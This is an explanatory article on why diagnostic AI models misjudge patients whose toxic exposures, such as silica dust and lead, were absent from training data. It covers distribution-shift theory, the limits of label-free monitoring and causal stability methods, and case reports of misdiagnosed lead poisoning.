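# How diagnostic models fail patients whose toxic exposures were absent from the training data

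## Diagnostic models, exposures and the patients behind the training data

A diagnostic model is a computer program that uses a patient's scans, test results or records to estimate how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers build it from the data of past patients with confirmed diagnoses. Those patients are the training population, and the people on whom clinics then use the model are the deployment population. The model's estimates hold for the deployment population only to the extent that it resembles the training population. The two can differ in exposure, meaning contact with a substance in the air, water, food, home or workplace that can change health or test results. Examples are silica dust, polluted air, lead and arsenic.

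A retired gold miner in southern Africa may have silicosis, lung scarring caused by years of breathing silica dust. When he has a chest X-ray, computer-aided detection (CAD) software may score the image for signs of tuberculosis (TB). The World Health Organization (WHO) endorses CAD for TB screening in place of human readers, though on low-certainty evidence. Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Case for Local AI Development* that silicosis can hide TB on an X-ray or imitate it, and that developers trained the existing TB programs on populations with little or no silicosis. A high score for this man might therefore mean TB, silicosis or both. The diagnosis determines how doctors treat him and affects his claim to compensation.

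### Inputs, scores and measures of accuracy

The input to a model can be an image, as it is for the miner, or a short list of numbers. In *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) used twelve vital signs and laboratory results, the patient's age, and whether the stay was for planned surgery to estimate the probability that an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. The inputs include nothing about the patient's work, home or water supply. The model predicts an outcome rather than diagnosing a disease, but diagnostic models that run on patient records are built in much the same way.

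A diagnostic model produces a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease who score above the threshold, and specificity is the share of patients without it who score below. Lowering the threshold detects more of the sick but raises more false alarms. In *Accuracy of Computer-Aided Detection of Occupational Lung Disease*, Ehrlich, Barker and colleagues (2022) tested two commercial programs on X-rays from 501 former miners. They required a sensitivity of at least 90% and then calculated the resulting specificity.

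The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without a threshold. It is the chance that a model scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends on the comparison patients as well as the software. In one study of miners that Terespolsky and colleagues cite, the best AUC was above 0.98 against normal X-rays, but 0.81 for identifying TB alone when the comparison included silicosis.

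A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which the outcome occurs. If it gives a hundred patients a risk of 20%, about twenty of them should have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated, since halving every predicted risk doesn't change the ranking or, therefore, the AUC. When Singh and colleagues moved their models between ten American hospitals, the median AUC was 0.80, which other studies have considered acceptable, but the median calibration slope was 0.85, when it should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the model overstates high risks and understates low ones.

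All of these measures require a reference diagnosis, which developers and testers treat as correct. For TB it may be a laboratory test for the bacterium or an expert's reading of the X-ray. Ehrlich and colleagues used the readings of occupational medicine specialists and made no distinction between past and active TB. A program whose output always matches such a reader's diagnoses also repeats the reader's mistakes. Diagnosis codes in hospital records raise a similar problem. CLAI's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025), from a research group at Massachusetts General Hospital, gives the example of dementia, which one hospital codes after brain imaging and a specialist's assessment and another codes during a rushed emergency visit. In principle, exposures make this problem worse, because if doctors at the hospitals that supplied the training data mistook lead poisoning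 for another illness, the wrong diagnosis would be recorded as correct.

### Distribution shift

Developers often assume that a model's training data and the data it receives in use come from the same statistical distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption". Distribution shift is any departure from this assumption. In the notation used here, x is the input, y is the diagnosis and p(y|x) is the probability of the diagnosis given the input.

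In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but p(y|x) does not. For instance, dirty air might make low lung-function readings more common in a city without changing the probability of chronic lung disease at any given reading.

In prevalence shift, also called label shift, the frequency of each disease, p(y), changes, but how the disease looks, p(x|y), stays the same. TB among South African gold miners has run at two to three times the rate in the general population. Suppose a program has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 20 people in 1,000 have TB, it flags 18 of them along with 294 others, so about 6% of those flagged have TB. If 60 in 1,000 have TB, that share rises to 16%. The probability that a positive result is correct changes with prevalence, but anyone who knows the new prevalence can recalculate it.

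Concept shift is harder to repair. The link between findings and disease changes, so the same input indicates a different diagnosis, or the same diagnosis with a different probability. Small shadows scattered through both lungs may indicate TB in a population without dust exposure and silicosis among miners. If 80 of 100 training patients with such shadows had TB, the model would estimate an 80% probability of TB. If 300 people whose shadows came from silicosis alone then joined the patient population, the true share would fall to 80 in 400, or 20%, but the model's estimate would stay at 80%.

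The right term can depend on which answers a model can give. Terespolsky and colleagues describe the near-absence of silicosis from training data as a label shift, which fits a program that lists silicosis among its diagnoses. But if a program answers only "TB" or "not TB", the silicosis patients fall into "not TB" and change what that category looks like.

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) describes a patient or group unlike those the model was trained on. In *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) distinguish four meanings of the term and warn that researchers may believe they have made general progress when it holds only in limited cases. According to Yang and colleagues' survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most of the technical literature uses the term for an input from a category absent from the training labels, and a smaller part also uses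 it for covariate shift.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2022) points out that the usual definition of OOD depends on the task and the training data, not on the model's answers, so a model may get an OOD patient right and a familiar one wrong. An OOD patient may also be within the model's intended use. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the conditions in which a system is supposed to work from the part of them that the model has learned, and give the example of a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. The miner is in much the same position, since WHO names silica-exposed people as a group for systematic TB screening.

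A model also cannot be relied on to be unsure about an OOD patient. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier cannot be expected to recognise inputs from outside the categories it was trained on, and may misclassify them with confidence. A patient with an unusual exposure may also have entirely ordinary inputs, leaving the software nothing unfamiliar to detect.

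### Why exposures are missing from the data

Part of the explanation is geographic. Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022), in *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, hand-labelled a sample of clinical AI papers published in 2019. Among the papers that named their data sources, the United States supplied 40.8% of the datasets and China 13.7%, together over half. This share covers clinical AI generally, although people sometimes quote it as a fact about public medical imaging datasets. Radiology was the largest specialty, at 40% of the studies.

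Newer counts also find geographic concentration, though not always in the same countries. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) reports that 70% of competition tasks used American data and 16% used Chinese data (a task can draw on several countries). About 75% of public abdominal CT datasets come from the United States, Canada and Europe, according to *State of abdominal CT datasets* (2026), and the 2025 preprint of that review adds that most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East are absent. The spread is wider for commercial software that reads eye images. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) traced a quarter of 192 datasets to low- and middle-income countries. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025), a review of 390 clinical AI studies, more models came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong (32%) than from the European Union (22%)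 or the United States (18%).

Country is only a crude stand-in for exposure. An American dataset can include stonecutters, and a Chinese one may include many people who have breathed heavily polluted air. The gap is more specific for silica. The international TB dataset that Terespolsky and colleagues used alongside their miners' X-rays contained no images from African populations, and they could not find an international chest X-ray dataset that included silicosis.

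Even when exposed people are in the data, their records rarely identify them as exposed. In *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records*, Abulibdeh, Tu and colleagues (2025) checked the summary fields in the family doctors' records of 4,375 adults in Ontario. They found an entry about occupation for 47.2%, but this includes people recorded only as "employed", "retired" or "unemployed", so a miner entered as "retired" would count. Only about 28% had a job title or specialization. Place of birth, which might hint at childhood exposures, was missing for about 84%.

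Searching additional sources fills some of the gaps in occupational data. *Text mining occupations from the mental health electronic health record* (2021) combined the occupation field with text mining of clinical notes in south London and found an occupation for 56.7% of patients. *Characterizing employment of colorectal cancer survivors using electronic health records* (2021) added insurance data for patients in one American health system and established employment status and industry for about half. All of these studies examined the kind of record that developers use to build diagnostic models, but not the training set of an actual model.

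A job title is a weak measure of exposure. Obele (2026), a specialist in occupational medicine writing about British records in *Making Work Visible in Health Data*, notes that two people with the same title may do very different tasks in very different environments. Address data can also lack detail. *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* (2025) found that broad geographic location was nearly always present in a Canadian cohort of 92,425 patients, but 52.9% lacked a neighbourhood deprivation score because the postal code was missing or incomplete. Linking a patient to a nearby smelter or a contaminated well would require at least a full postal code, and often a past address as well.

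Laboratories can measure metals in blood or urine, which could in principle reveal an exposure missing from the patient's history, but only if someone orders the test. *Heavy Metal Toxicity in Clinical and Environmental Health* (2026) describes taking an exposure history first, then choosing a test for the suspected metal: venous blood for lead, urine adjusted for creatinine for cadmium, and, for arsenic, a urine test that separates its chemical forms, taken after at least 48 hours without seafood. A doctor who has no exposure history, and so no reason to suspect arsenic, will not order the arsenic test, so the measurement will be missing too.

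Lead in young children is a favourable case for training data, because California requires tests at 12 and 24 months for children on Medi-Cal, its public insurance for low-income residents. Luc, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Blood lead levels among children aged 6–30 months*, followed members of a large Southern California health system from 2016 to September 2025. About 35% of the yearly records included a test, as did 43.7% of those for children on Medi-Cal. These figures understate coverage a little because a child need not have a test every year; about 52% of children had at least one. Nearly 98% of results were at the laboratory's lower reporting limit of 2.0 micrograms per decilitre, so a model trained on these records could not tell one low level from another.

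Adults tend to be tested for toxic exposures after something has already gone wrong. *Blood Lead Levels in Adults and Children of East Otago Communities* (2026) reports that 71% of adults in East Otago, New Zealand, had their blood lead measured after lead was discovered in the drinking water. Measurement does not always reveal the source, either. *Very High Blood Lead Levels Among Adults*, a count of American cases from 2002 to 2011, lists no known source for 32% of the 10,049 adults with levels between 40 and 59 micrograms per decilitre. National surveys are better at measuring people whom nobody suspects have been poisoned. The CDC's *What's New* (2026) lists blood lead, cadmium, mercury and manganese results from the American health survey NHANES for 2021 to 2023. However, these results come from a survey sample and do not fill the gaps in hospital records.

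### Models that ignore exposure

Most of the large literature on machine learning and toxic metals does not concern diagnostic models that lack exposure data. Liu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Machine Learning in the Research of Heavy Metal(loid)s-Related Risk*, reviewed 182 studies and found that four uses made up 80% of applications: assessing risk across a region, tracing its sources, analysing what drives it, and studying how metals cause disease. In such work, the model is meant to predict or explain the exposure or its effects.

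Other models take exposure as an input. *Developing machine learning models for predicting cardiovascular disease survival* (2025) used metals in the blood and urine of 4,924 NHANES participants to predict survival. Few clinics will have the measurements such a model needs. Exposure data also do not guarantee a better answer. Terespolsky and colleagues note that when researchers gave TB programs extra information such as age, sex and work history in a general South African population, some improved marginally and others did not.

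This failure occurs in ordinary diagnostic models, such as the TB program that reads the miner's X-ray. These models have no field for exposure, and their developers may never have considered it. Good results from a survival model that includes cadmium are not evidence about a heart-risk score that omits it.

The evidence on these ordinary models is direct for silica but mostly indirect for metals and polluted air. Researchers have run commercial X-ray software on images of silica-exposed miners and compared the output with specialists' readings. The evidence for metals and polluted air comes from case reports of poisoned patients, cohort studies of heart risk, and experiments on other kinds of dataset shift. These sources can show that an exposure changes a patient's findings or risk, but the claim that a particular model then misjudges the patient is usually an inference.

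## What theory shows about exposures that are not recorded

An unrecorded exposure can mislead a diagnostic model even if the developers made no mistakes and the exposure affects the body in the same way everywhere. This follows from basic probability. Let x stand for a patient's findings, y for the disease and e for the exposure, which is not among the model's inputs. Everyone with findings x is either exposed or unexposed, so the probability of disease among them has two parts:

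p(y|x) = p(y and exposed|x) + p(y and unexposed|x)

Each part equals the probability of disease within the group, multiplied by the group's share of the patients with those findings:

p(y|x) = p(y|x, exposed) × p(exposed|x) + p(y|x, unexposed) × p(unexposed|x)

If the exposure has several levels, the sum has one term for each. The probability of disease within each group depends on biology, while each group's share depends on who lives and works in the area. A model that never receives e can learn only the total, which depends on the shares in the training population.

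In a hypothetical example, 80% of unexposed patients with a certain pattern of findings have disease D, but only 20% of exposed patients with that pattern do, because the exposure can produce the pattern without the disease. In the training population, 1% of patients with the pattern are exposed, so the probability of D is 0.99 × 80% + 0.01 × 20% = 79.4%. In the deployment population, 40% of patients with the pattern are exposed, so the probability is 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 20% = 56%. A model trained without exposure data would still estimate 79.4%. A doctor who knew whether each patient was exposed would estimate 20% for exposed patients and 80% for unexposed patients, which is correct in both populations.

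With two groups, the error equals the difference between the groups' probabilities multiplied by the change in the exposed share. Here that is 60 points × 0.39, or about 23 points. The error is zero if the findings indicate the same probability of D in both groups, or if the exposed share has not changed. If the exposure made D more likely, the model would underestimate the risk instead. For silica the direction is hard to predict, because silicosis can look like TB on an X-ray but gold miners also have more TB.

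The model was just as wrong about exposed patients in the training data, giving them 79% instead of 20%. But they were only 1% of the patients with pattern X, so a test on similar data would hardly have revealed the problem.

Exposed people can make up 40% of patients with pattern X while being a much smaller share of the deployment population. If pattern X occurs in 5% of unexposed people and 25% of exposed people, a rise in exposure from 0.2% to about 12% of the population raises the exposed share of patients with pattern X from 1% to 40%.

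Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*, derive the general rule for any unrecorded subgroup. Write p for probabilities at the training site and q for those at the new site. They assume that only the sizes of the subgroups differ, so q(y|x, e) = p(y|x, e). Bayes' rule then gives each group's new share among patients with findings x, and the result is

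q(y|x) ∝ Σ p(y|x, e) × p(e|x) × q(e)/p(e)

where the sum runs over the groups and the sign ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". Each group keeps its old weight, multiplied by how much more common the group has become. In the invented example, the weight of the exposed rises about 58-fold and that of the unexposed falls slightly.

The usual corrections do not account for an unrecorded exposure. A correction for covariate shift gives more weight to training patients whose findings are common at the new site, but it assumes that the probability of disease given those findings, p(y|x), is the same at both sites, so the estimate for pattern X stays at 79%. A correction for prevalence shift rescales the estimate by the change in the overall frequency of the disease, so it would change nothing if that frequency were the same at both sites. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues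 show that both corrections leave an error that more data cannot remove.

### Unusual findings, changed meanings and missing answers

An exposure can make a patient's findings unusual. Heavy dust disease, for example, might produce an X-ray unlike any in the training data. The model must then extrapolate from quite different patients, and its output may be too high or too low. This is the most hopeful case for safety because software can at least try to flag the unfamiliar input. Experiments are needed to determine how well such detectors work.

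In other cases, the findings may be ordinary and only their meaning may change, as in the example of pattern X. Lead can cause anaemia and abdominal pain, but so can many more common conditions. A record that lists only those two findings contains nothing unusual to flag. The inference that a particular model would misjudge such a patient comes from the formula, and the theory papers did not test it.

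The exposure may also cause a disease that is missing from the model's list of answers. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard set-up, in which a classifier scores each answer on a fixed list, the scores add up to one, and the answer with the highest score is chosen. Suppose a chest X-ray program can only answer TB, pneumonia or lung cancer, and a patient has only silicosis. The program might give the three diseases low raw weights of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02, which become 60%, 20% and 20% when divided by their total. It has to choose a wrong answer, and that answer may have a fairly high probability because the scores only compare the diseases on the list. Recalibration can change the percentages, but it can't add silicosis to the list.

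A program that answers only "TB" or "not TB" avoids this trap, but the same shadows now mean something different. Real exposures can combine all three problems. X-rays from a group of miners could include some that look strange and others that look like textbook TB.

### What data without diagnoses can reveal

Hospitals receive new findings immediately, but confirmed diagnoses arrive late or not at all, so it would be useful to detect the failure from the findings alone. This is impossible, however many findings are collected, when the distribution of findings, p(x), stays the same while the probability of each diagnosis given the findings, p(y|x), changes. In such a pure concept shift, every statistic computed from x, including the model's own score and confidence, keeps the same distribution, because that distribution depends only on p(x).

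Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrated the point with 1.37 million consumer loans. Four monitors tracked the distribution of scores, the inputs, the uncertainty of predictions and the model's confidence. When Solozobov changed the outcomes but not the inputs, none of the four readings changed at all. This result was guaranteed, so the experiment checks the reasoning rather than providing new evidence for it. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, makes the same distinction between changes in inputs, which can be detected without labels (confirmed outcomes), and concept shift, which cannot.

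This may matter less for exposures than it first appears, because an exposure that changes the meaning of findings often changes their frequency as well. When the exposed share of a population changes, the frequency of a pattern changes by that amount multiplied by the difference between the pattern's rates in exposed and unexposed people. The distribution of inputs therefore stays the same only if both groups show every pattern equally often. In the invented example they do not, and pattern X rises from about 5.0% of the population to 7.4%, which a monitor could detect. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call this a confounder shift in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. A change in a hidden common cause of the findings and the disease alters p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) together, even if every causal mechanism remains the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection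 without Labels* (2025) also includes such mixed changes among those that unlabelled data can reveal.

But an alarm does not show why pattern X has risen to 7.4%, and there are at least three possible explanations. If exposure has become more common, the true probability of D among patients with the pattern is 56%. If the clinic is attracting more patients with the pattern, and the pattern predicts D as well as it did before, the probability is still 79%. If D itself has become more common, the probability has risen to at least 86%. The findings are identical in all three cases, so they cannot show whether the model is now too confident, about right or not confident enough.

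Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose someone knows everything about the training data, including the diagnoses, and everything about the new inputs. They can work out an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new patients only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible p(y|x). Without such assumptions, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best possible model for the new site. So no single method can work for every kind of shift. A method that is correct under covariate shift gives the wrong answer under prevalence shift, and vice versa.

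Despite the proof, the same paper offers a practical method for estimating accuracy on new, unlabelled cases. The method uses labelled data from the original source to find a confidence threshold such that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new cases above that threshold is then the estimate of the model's accuracy on them. On standard image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. However, the method would fail on pattern X, because every patient with the pattern receives the same 79% score at both sites, so the estimated accuracy for these patients cannot fall.

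### Assumptions that restore an answer

The impossibility result means that any estimate depends on assumptions, but some assumptions are easy to defend. If a developer knows that the two sites differ only in how common the disease is, they can validly correct for prevalence shift. For exposures, the natural assumption is that each exposure group has the same biology at both sites and only the sizes of the groups differ.

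If the training data record exposure, this assumption can be enough even when the new site does not record it. In the invented example, the training data would show that pattern X occurs in 5% of unexposed people and 25% of exposed people. If 7.35% of people at the new site have pattern X, then 11.8% of the population is exposed, since 0.118 × 25% + 0.882 × 5% = 7.35%. It follows that 40% of patients with pattern X are exposed, and the probability of D is 56%. The calculation needs no diagnoses from the new site, but it depends on the assumption. If pattern X had become more common for some other reason, the same arithmetic would give a precise but wrong answer.

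Exposure is usually missing from the training data as well. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues show that the right answer can still be recovered if the training data contain two substitutes. One is a proxy, a variable that carries indirect information about which hidden group a patient belongs to. They suggest using the region where a patient lives as a proxy for income, and region could also indicate polluted air or water. The other is an intermediate "concept", such as a doctor's summary of the findings, that links the findings to the disease within each group. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to work without a concept when the training data come from several sites with different mixtures of the hidden groups. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) deals with weaker proxies, which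 can look the same for different hidden groups.

These methods require a proxy that varies with the exposure and has at least as many categories as there are hidden groups. More importantly, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues require every group at the new site to have been present in the training data. If 1% of the training patients with pattern X were exposed, the methods have some data to learn from, but if none were, p(y|x, exposed) is unknown and reweighting the existing patients cannot supply it. The theory therefore helps more with exposures that were rare in the training data than with those that were absent.

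### Blind spots of monitors, and what a few diagnoses add

Monitors also miss some changes, because most of them reduce each case to a single score. A conformal test martingale, for example, scores how typical each new case is and compares that score with those of earlier cases to produce a number between 0 and 1. As long as the source of the data has not changed, these numbers are spread evenly over that range. The monitor tracks the winnings from hypothetical bets that the numbers will be uneven, which grow if they are.

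Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a large change that leaves the numbers perfectly even. He simulated pairs of correlated quantities and used one to predict the other. When he moved both averages from 0 to 2, the monitor's winnings passed 10 to the power of 255. When he moved them to 20 and 10 instead, the winnings did not grow, although the old and new data formed completely separate clusters. The monitor missed the second change because it left the relationship between the two quantities intact, and the score measured only that relationship.

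This case shows only that a monitor cannot detect a change that its score does not reflect. The change it missed was harmless, since the predictions remained valid. It was not concept shift, because the meaning of the input stayed the same.

Hallberg Szabadváry's follow-up, *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), gives an example closer to a missing diagnosis. He trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits, with 92.6% accuracy, and used its highest probability as the monitor's score. He then replaced each digit with a handwritten letter that had received nearly the same score. Every answer the classifier could give was now wrong, but the monitor behaved as it had with digits. Letters that had not been matched by score set it off quickly. Because he chose the letters deliberately, the experiment proves that such a blind spot exists but doesn't show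 how often a real exposure would go undetected.

One remedy is to monitor several scores, but this either produces more false alarms or requires a stricter threshold for each score. In theory, the best score compares how likely each case is under the new distribution and under the old one, and it has no blind spot for that particular change. However, developers must know the new distribution beforehand to use this score. For a known hazard such as silica, a developer with X-rays of silicosis could approximate the score, but developers cannot design one for an exposure that nobody suspects.

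Confirmed diagnoses help much more directly. Of 50 patients with pattern X at the new site, about 40 would have disease D if the model's estimate still held. With 40% exposed, the expected number is 28, and chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. *Testing for concept shift online* (2020) describes a test that accumulates evidence as labels arrive and distinguishes concept shift from prevalence shift. If labels are expensive, *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) proposes testing for signs of change first, then requesting labels to check any alarm. These methods all assume that the new diagnoses are correct, which is doubtful if the local doctors do not recognise the exposure either.

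### Causal diagrams and stable models

The methods so far react to data from the new site. Another approach is to decide in advance which relationships are likely to change and build a model that doesn't use them. This can be done with causal diagrams, in which circles represent variables, arrows represent direct influences, and squares mark the mechanisms that differ between sites.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, give the example of diagnosing lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the records omit, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. An ordinary model learns to treat aspirin use as a sign of cancer, because smokers are more likely to be prescribed it. But prescribing habits vary between hospitals,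 and the inference fails where they differ from those in the training data.

They call a model stable if its predictions do not depend on any mechanism marked with a square. The simplest way to achieve this is to drop inputs, but here both inputs would have to go. Aspirin use depends on the hospital's habits, and so does chest pain, because aspirin relieves it. The model could then predict only the overall frequency of lung cancer. Their alternative, graph surgery, calculates what the probabilities would be if someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking. The estimate is then proportional to p(cancer) × p(pain|cancer, aspirin). It uses the fact that aspirin dulls pain but ignores what a prescription suggests about smoking.

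In the harder case of an unrecorded toxic exposure, the square points to the exposure, which has arrows to both the findings and the disease. By the same rules, no selection of findings gives a stable probability of disease, and even the overall frequency of the disease changes between sites. Recording the exposure solves the problem, because p(y|x, e) is the same everywhere. A finding that depends only on the disease also keeps its value as evidence. The TB bacterium in a sputum sample is a plausible example, though turning the result into a probability still requires the local frequency of TB. These conclusions come from applying the rules to exposures, and nobody has tested them on poisoned patients.

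The diagrams also help in choosing a remedy. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs look different there, so the investigators reweight the data, which barely helps. The inputs differ because the hospital uses different monitoring equipment, and the correct solution is to calibrate the measurements. A hidden exposure could produce similar statistics, but recalibrating the equipment would not correct for it. This approach requires a correct diagram. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real diagrams are often incomplete, and an exposure that nobody has thought of will not appear in one.

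Stability also reduces accuracy, because a stable model ignores relationships that vary between sites, even though they can be informative at most sites. In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, an ordinary model did better than the stable ones near the training conditions, but its error grew rapidly as conditions moved away from them. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019) measured the trade-off on 17,379 hours of bike-rental records in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*. They trained models on one season and tested them on the others. The ordinary model used all the weather data, and the stable one used only humidity and wind speed.

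| Squared error | Ordinary model | Stable model |
|---|---|---|
| Median, same season | 37 | 41 |
| Average, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model did worse on average than the ordinary model, even in the new seasons, but its errors varied far less, which gives some protection against the worst case. The bike rental data can't show how large this trade-off would be in medicine, but the choice would be similar. A developer who averages over many hospitals might reasonably prefer the ordinary model, while the stable one might suit a mining clinic that sees the unfavourable case every day.

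### Ranking and calibration

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, Van Amsterdam (2025) argues that discrimination (measured by the AUC) and calibration respond differently to a new population, depending on whether the model predicts causes or effects.

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the findings. If the disease becomes more common but produces the same findings, the distribution of findings given disease status, p(x|y), stays the same. Sensitivity depends only on patients with the disease and specificity only on those without it, so neither changes, and neither does the AUC. Calibration worsens because the same findings are now more likely to indicate disease. In prognosis, the inputs are often causes of a later outcome, such as age and diabetes for a heart attack. If the new population is older but age carries the same risk, the probability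 of the outcome given the inputs, p(y|x), stays the same and the model stays calibrated. The AUC can change because patients with similar risks are harder to rank.

Van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on published cardiovascular models, using 1,170 validation studies of 342 models. The relative change in AUC varied 8.2 times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which is the direction the theory predicts. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the studies had no usable data on calibration, so half of the theory remains untested.

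A hidden exposure that affects both the findings and the disease fits neither pattern. Van Amsterdam shows that neither p(x|y) nor p(y|x) then carries over to the new site, so neither discrimination nor calibration is guaranteed. The lower AUC for TB among miners when the comparison included patients with silicosis is consistent with this, because silicosis changes what patients without TB look like. A marked fall in a diagnostic model's AUC at a new site is therefore a sign that more than the frequency of the disease has changed.

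An unrecorded exposure also limits what recalibration can do. With enough local diagnoses, a hospital could lower the model's estimate for pattern X from 79% to 56%, the actual rate among its patients with that pattern. The model would then be well calibrated for these patients as a group, but 56% would still be wrong for each patient, because the probability is 80% for the unexposed and 20% for the exposed. Distinguishing the two groups requires either asking about exposure or running a further test whose result differs between them.

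## Case reports and chart studies of poisoned patients

Pattern X is hypothetical, but doctors do see findings that indicate a common disease in most patients and poisoning in a few. Published case reports describe the test results, the first diagnosis and what changed it. They are direct evidence about clinicians but only indirect evidence about models.

### Lead

Lead disrupts the production of haem, the part of haemoglobin that holds oxygen. It blocks the enzyme that converts delta-aminolevulinic acid (ALA) into porphobilinogen, and another that completes the haem. The patient becomes anaemic, and the unused ALA builds up. Shabani, Hadeiy and colleagues (2020) explain in *Lead poisoning; a neglected potential diagnosis in abdominal pain* that lead also disturbs the movement of the gut, which partly accounts for patients' abdominal pain and constipation. It damages nerves too, typically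 starting with those that lift the wrists and fingers. Lead poisoning can therefore change a patient's blood count, liver tests and symptoms, but none of these changes is specific to lead.

*Lead Poisoning Can Be Easily Misdiagnosed as Acute Porphyria* (Tsai, Huang and Cheng, 2017) describes a 48-year-old farmer in Taiwan who had had cramping abdominal pain for a month. His haemoglobin was 9.4 g/dL (normal is at least 13.5), and his abdominal CT scan was normal. The doctors admitted him with "nonspecific abdominal pain". After a urine test for porphyrins came back positive, they diagnosed acute intermittent porphyria, a disorder of the haem pathway, which lead also disrupts. They treated him for porphyria, but the pain continued.

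When his doctors took his history again, he mentioned herbal pills that a local clinic had prescribed for difficulty urinating. The pills contained up to 90 parts per million of lead, and his blood lead was 62.8 micrograms per decilitre (µg/dL). Porphyria raises both ALA and porphobilinogen in the urine. His ALA was more than ten times the upper limit but his porphobilinogen was normal, because lead blocks the conversion of ALA to porphobilinogen. The pain went away after chelation, a treatment that binds lead so that the body can excrete it.

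The porphyrin test is a real example of a finding whose meaning depends on exposure. The first blood test had also shown basophilic stippling, small dots in the red cells that are a classic sign of lead poisoning, but the doctors didn't recognise its meaning until they knew about the pills. A model given only the numbers from his blood count wouldn't have had that clue.

Doctors have mistaken the pain of lead poisoning for appendicitis and kidney stones. *Appendectomy due to lead poisoning* (Mohammadi, Mehrparvar and Aghilinejad, 2008) describes a battery worker whose surgeons removed a normal appendix. In *Chronic lead poisoning induced abdominal pain and anemia* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), doctors first diagnosed a 28-year-old man with renal colic, the pain of a kidney stone.

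The same confusion occurred on a far larger scale in Iran in 2016, when lead contaminated the illegal opium supply, probably because dealers added it for weight. *Lead poisoning outbreak among opium users in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (Ghane, Zamani and colleagues, 2018) reports that Tehran's two main referral hospitals treated 4,294 people for lead poisoning between February 2016 and August 2017. In a sample of 80 inpatients, the average blood lead was 140 µg/dL. Doctors around the country had at first diagnosed acute abdominal emergencies, and many patients had unnecessary surgery, though the paper doesn't give the number. A record of opium use would not have been enough to identify lead poisoning, because opium causes constipation even without lead.

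Shabani and colleagues' study, at one of those hospitals, comes closest to providing a rate. Between July 2017 and January 2018 they measured blood lead in 125 patients whose abdominal pain was unexplained or had not responded to treatment. Twenty-eight of them (22.4%) had levels above 30 µg/dL. These patients had a median haemoglobin of 11.7 g/dL, compared with 13.8 in the others, and a median white cell count of 12,100 per microlitre, compared with 7,800. A high white count usually makes doctors think of infection. Haemoglobin in the poisoned patients ranged from 7.4 to 15.2 g/dL, within the other patients' range of 3.0 to 17.2, so software that flagged unfamiliar haemoglobin values would have missed all the poisoned patients.

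Exposure separated the patients much better. Of the 125, 83 had a history of opium dependence, including all 28 with lead poisoning. The rate was 34% in that group and zero among the other 42. As in the invented example, a model without this information would assign both groups the average risk, here 22%. These figures come from one hospital during an outbreak and don't apply elsewhere.

Doctors may also leave the lead test until last. *Lead poisoning and its clinical manifestation in opium users* (Baberi, Banihashemi et al., 2026) reviewed 20 patients from Shiraz whose doctors considered lead only after examination, scans and laboratory tests had failed to explain the symptoms. Sixteen patients had acute abdominal pain, 18 had muscle weakness, and three died.

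In March 2010, children with convulsions and high fevers came to Médecins Sans Frontières clinics in Zamfara State, Nigeria, where staff treated them for severe malaria and meningitis. When the children did not recover, the staff sent blood samples to a German laboratory, which confirmed lead poisoning. Families had been processing gold ore in their homes, and one vein of the ore contained more than 10% lead. *Environmental Remediation to Address Childhood Lead Poisoning Epidemic* (Tirima, Bartrem and colleagues, 2016) puts the number of child deaths at 400 to 500, and *Assessment of Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged ≤5 Years* (Bashir, Umar-Tsafe and colleagues, 2014) puts it at about 400.

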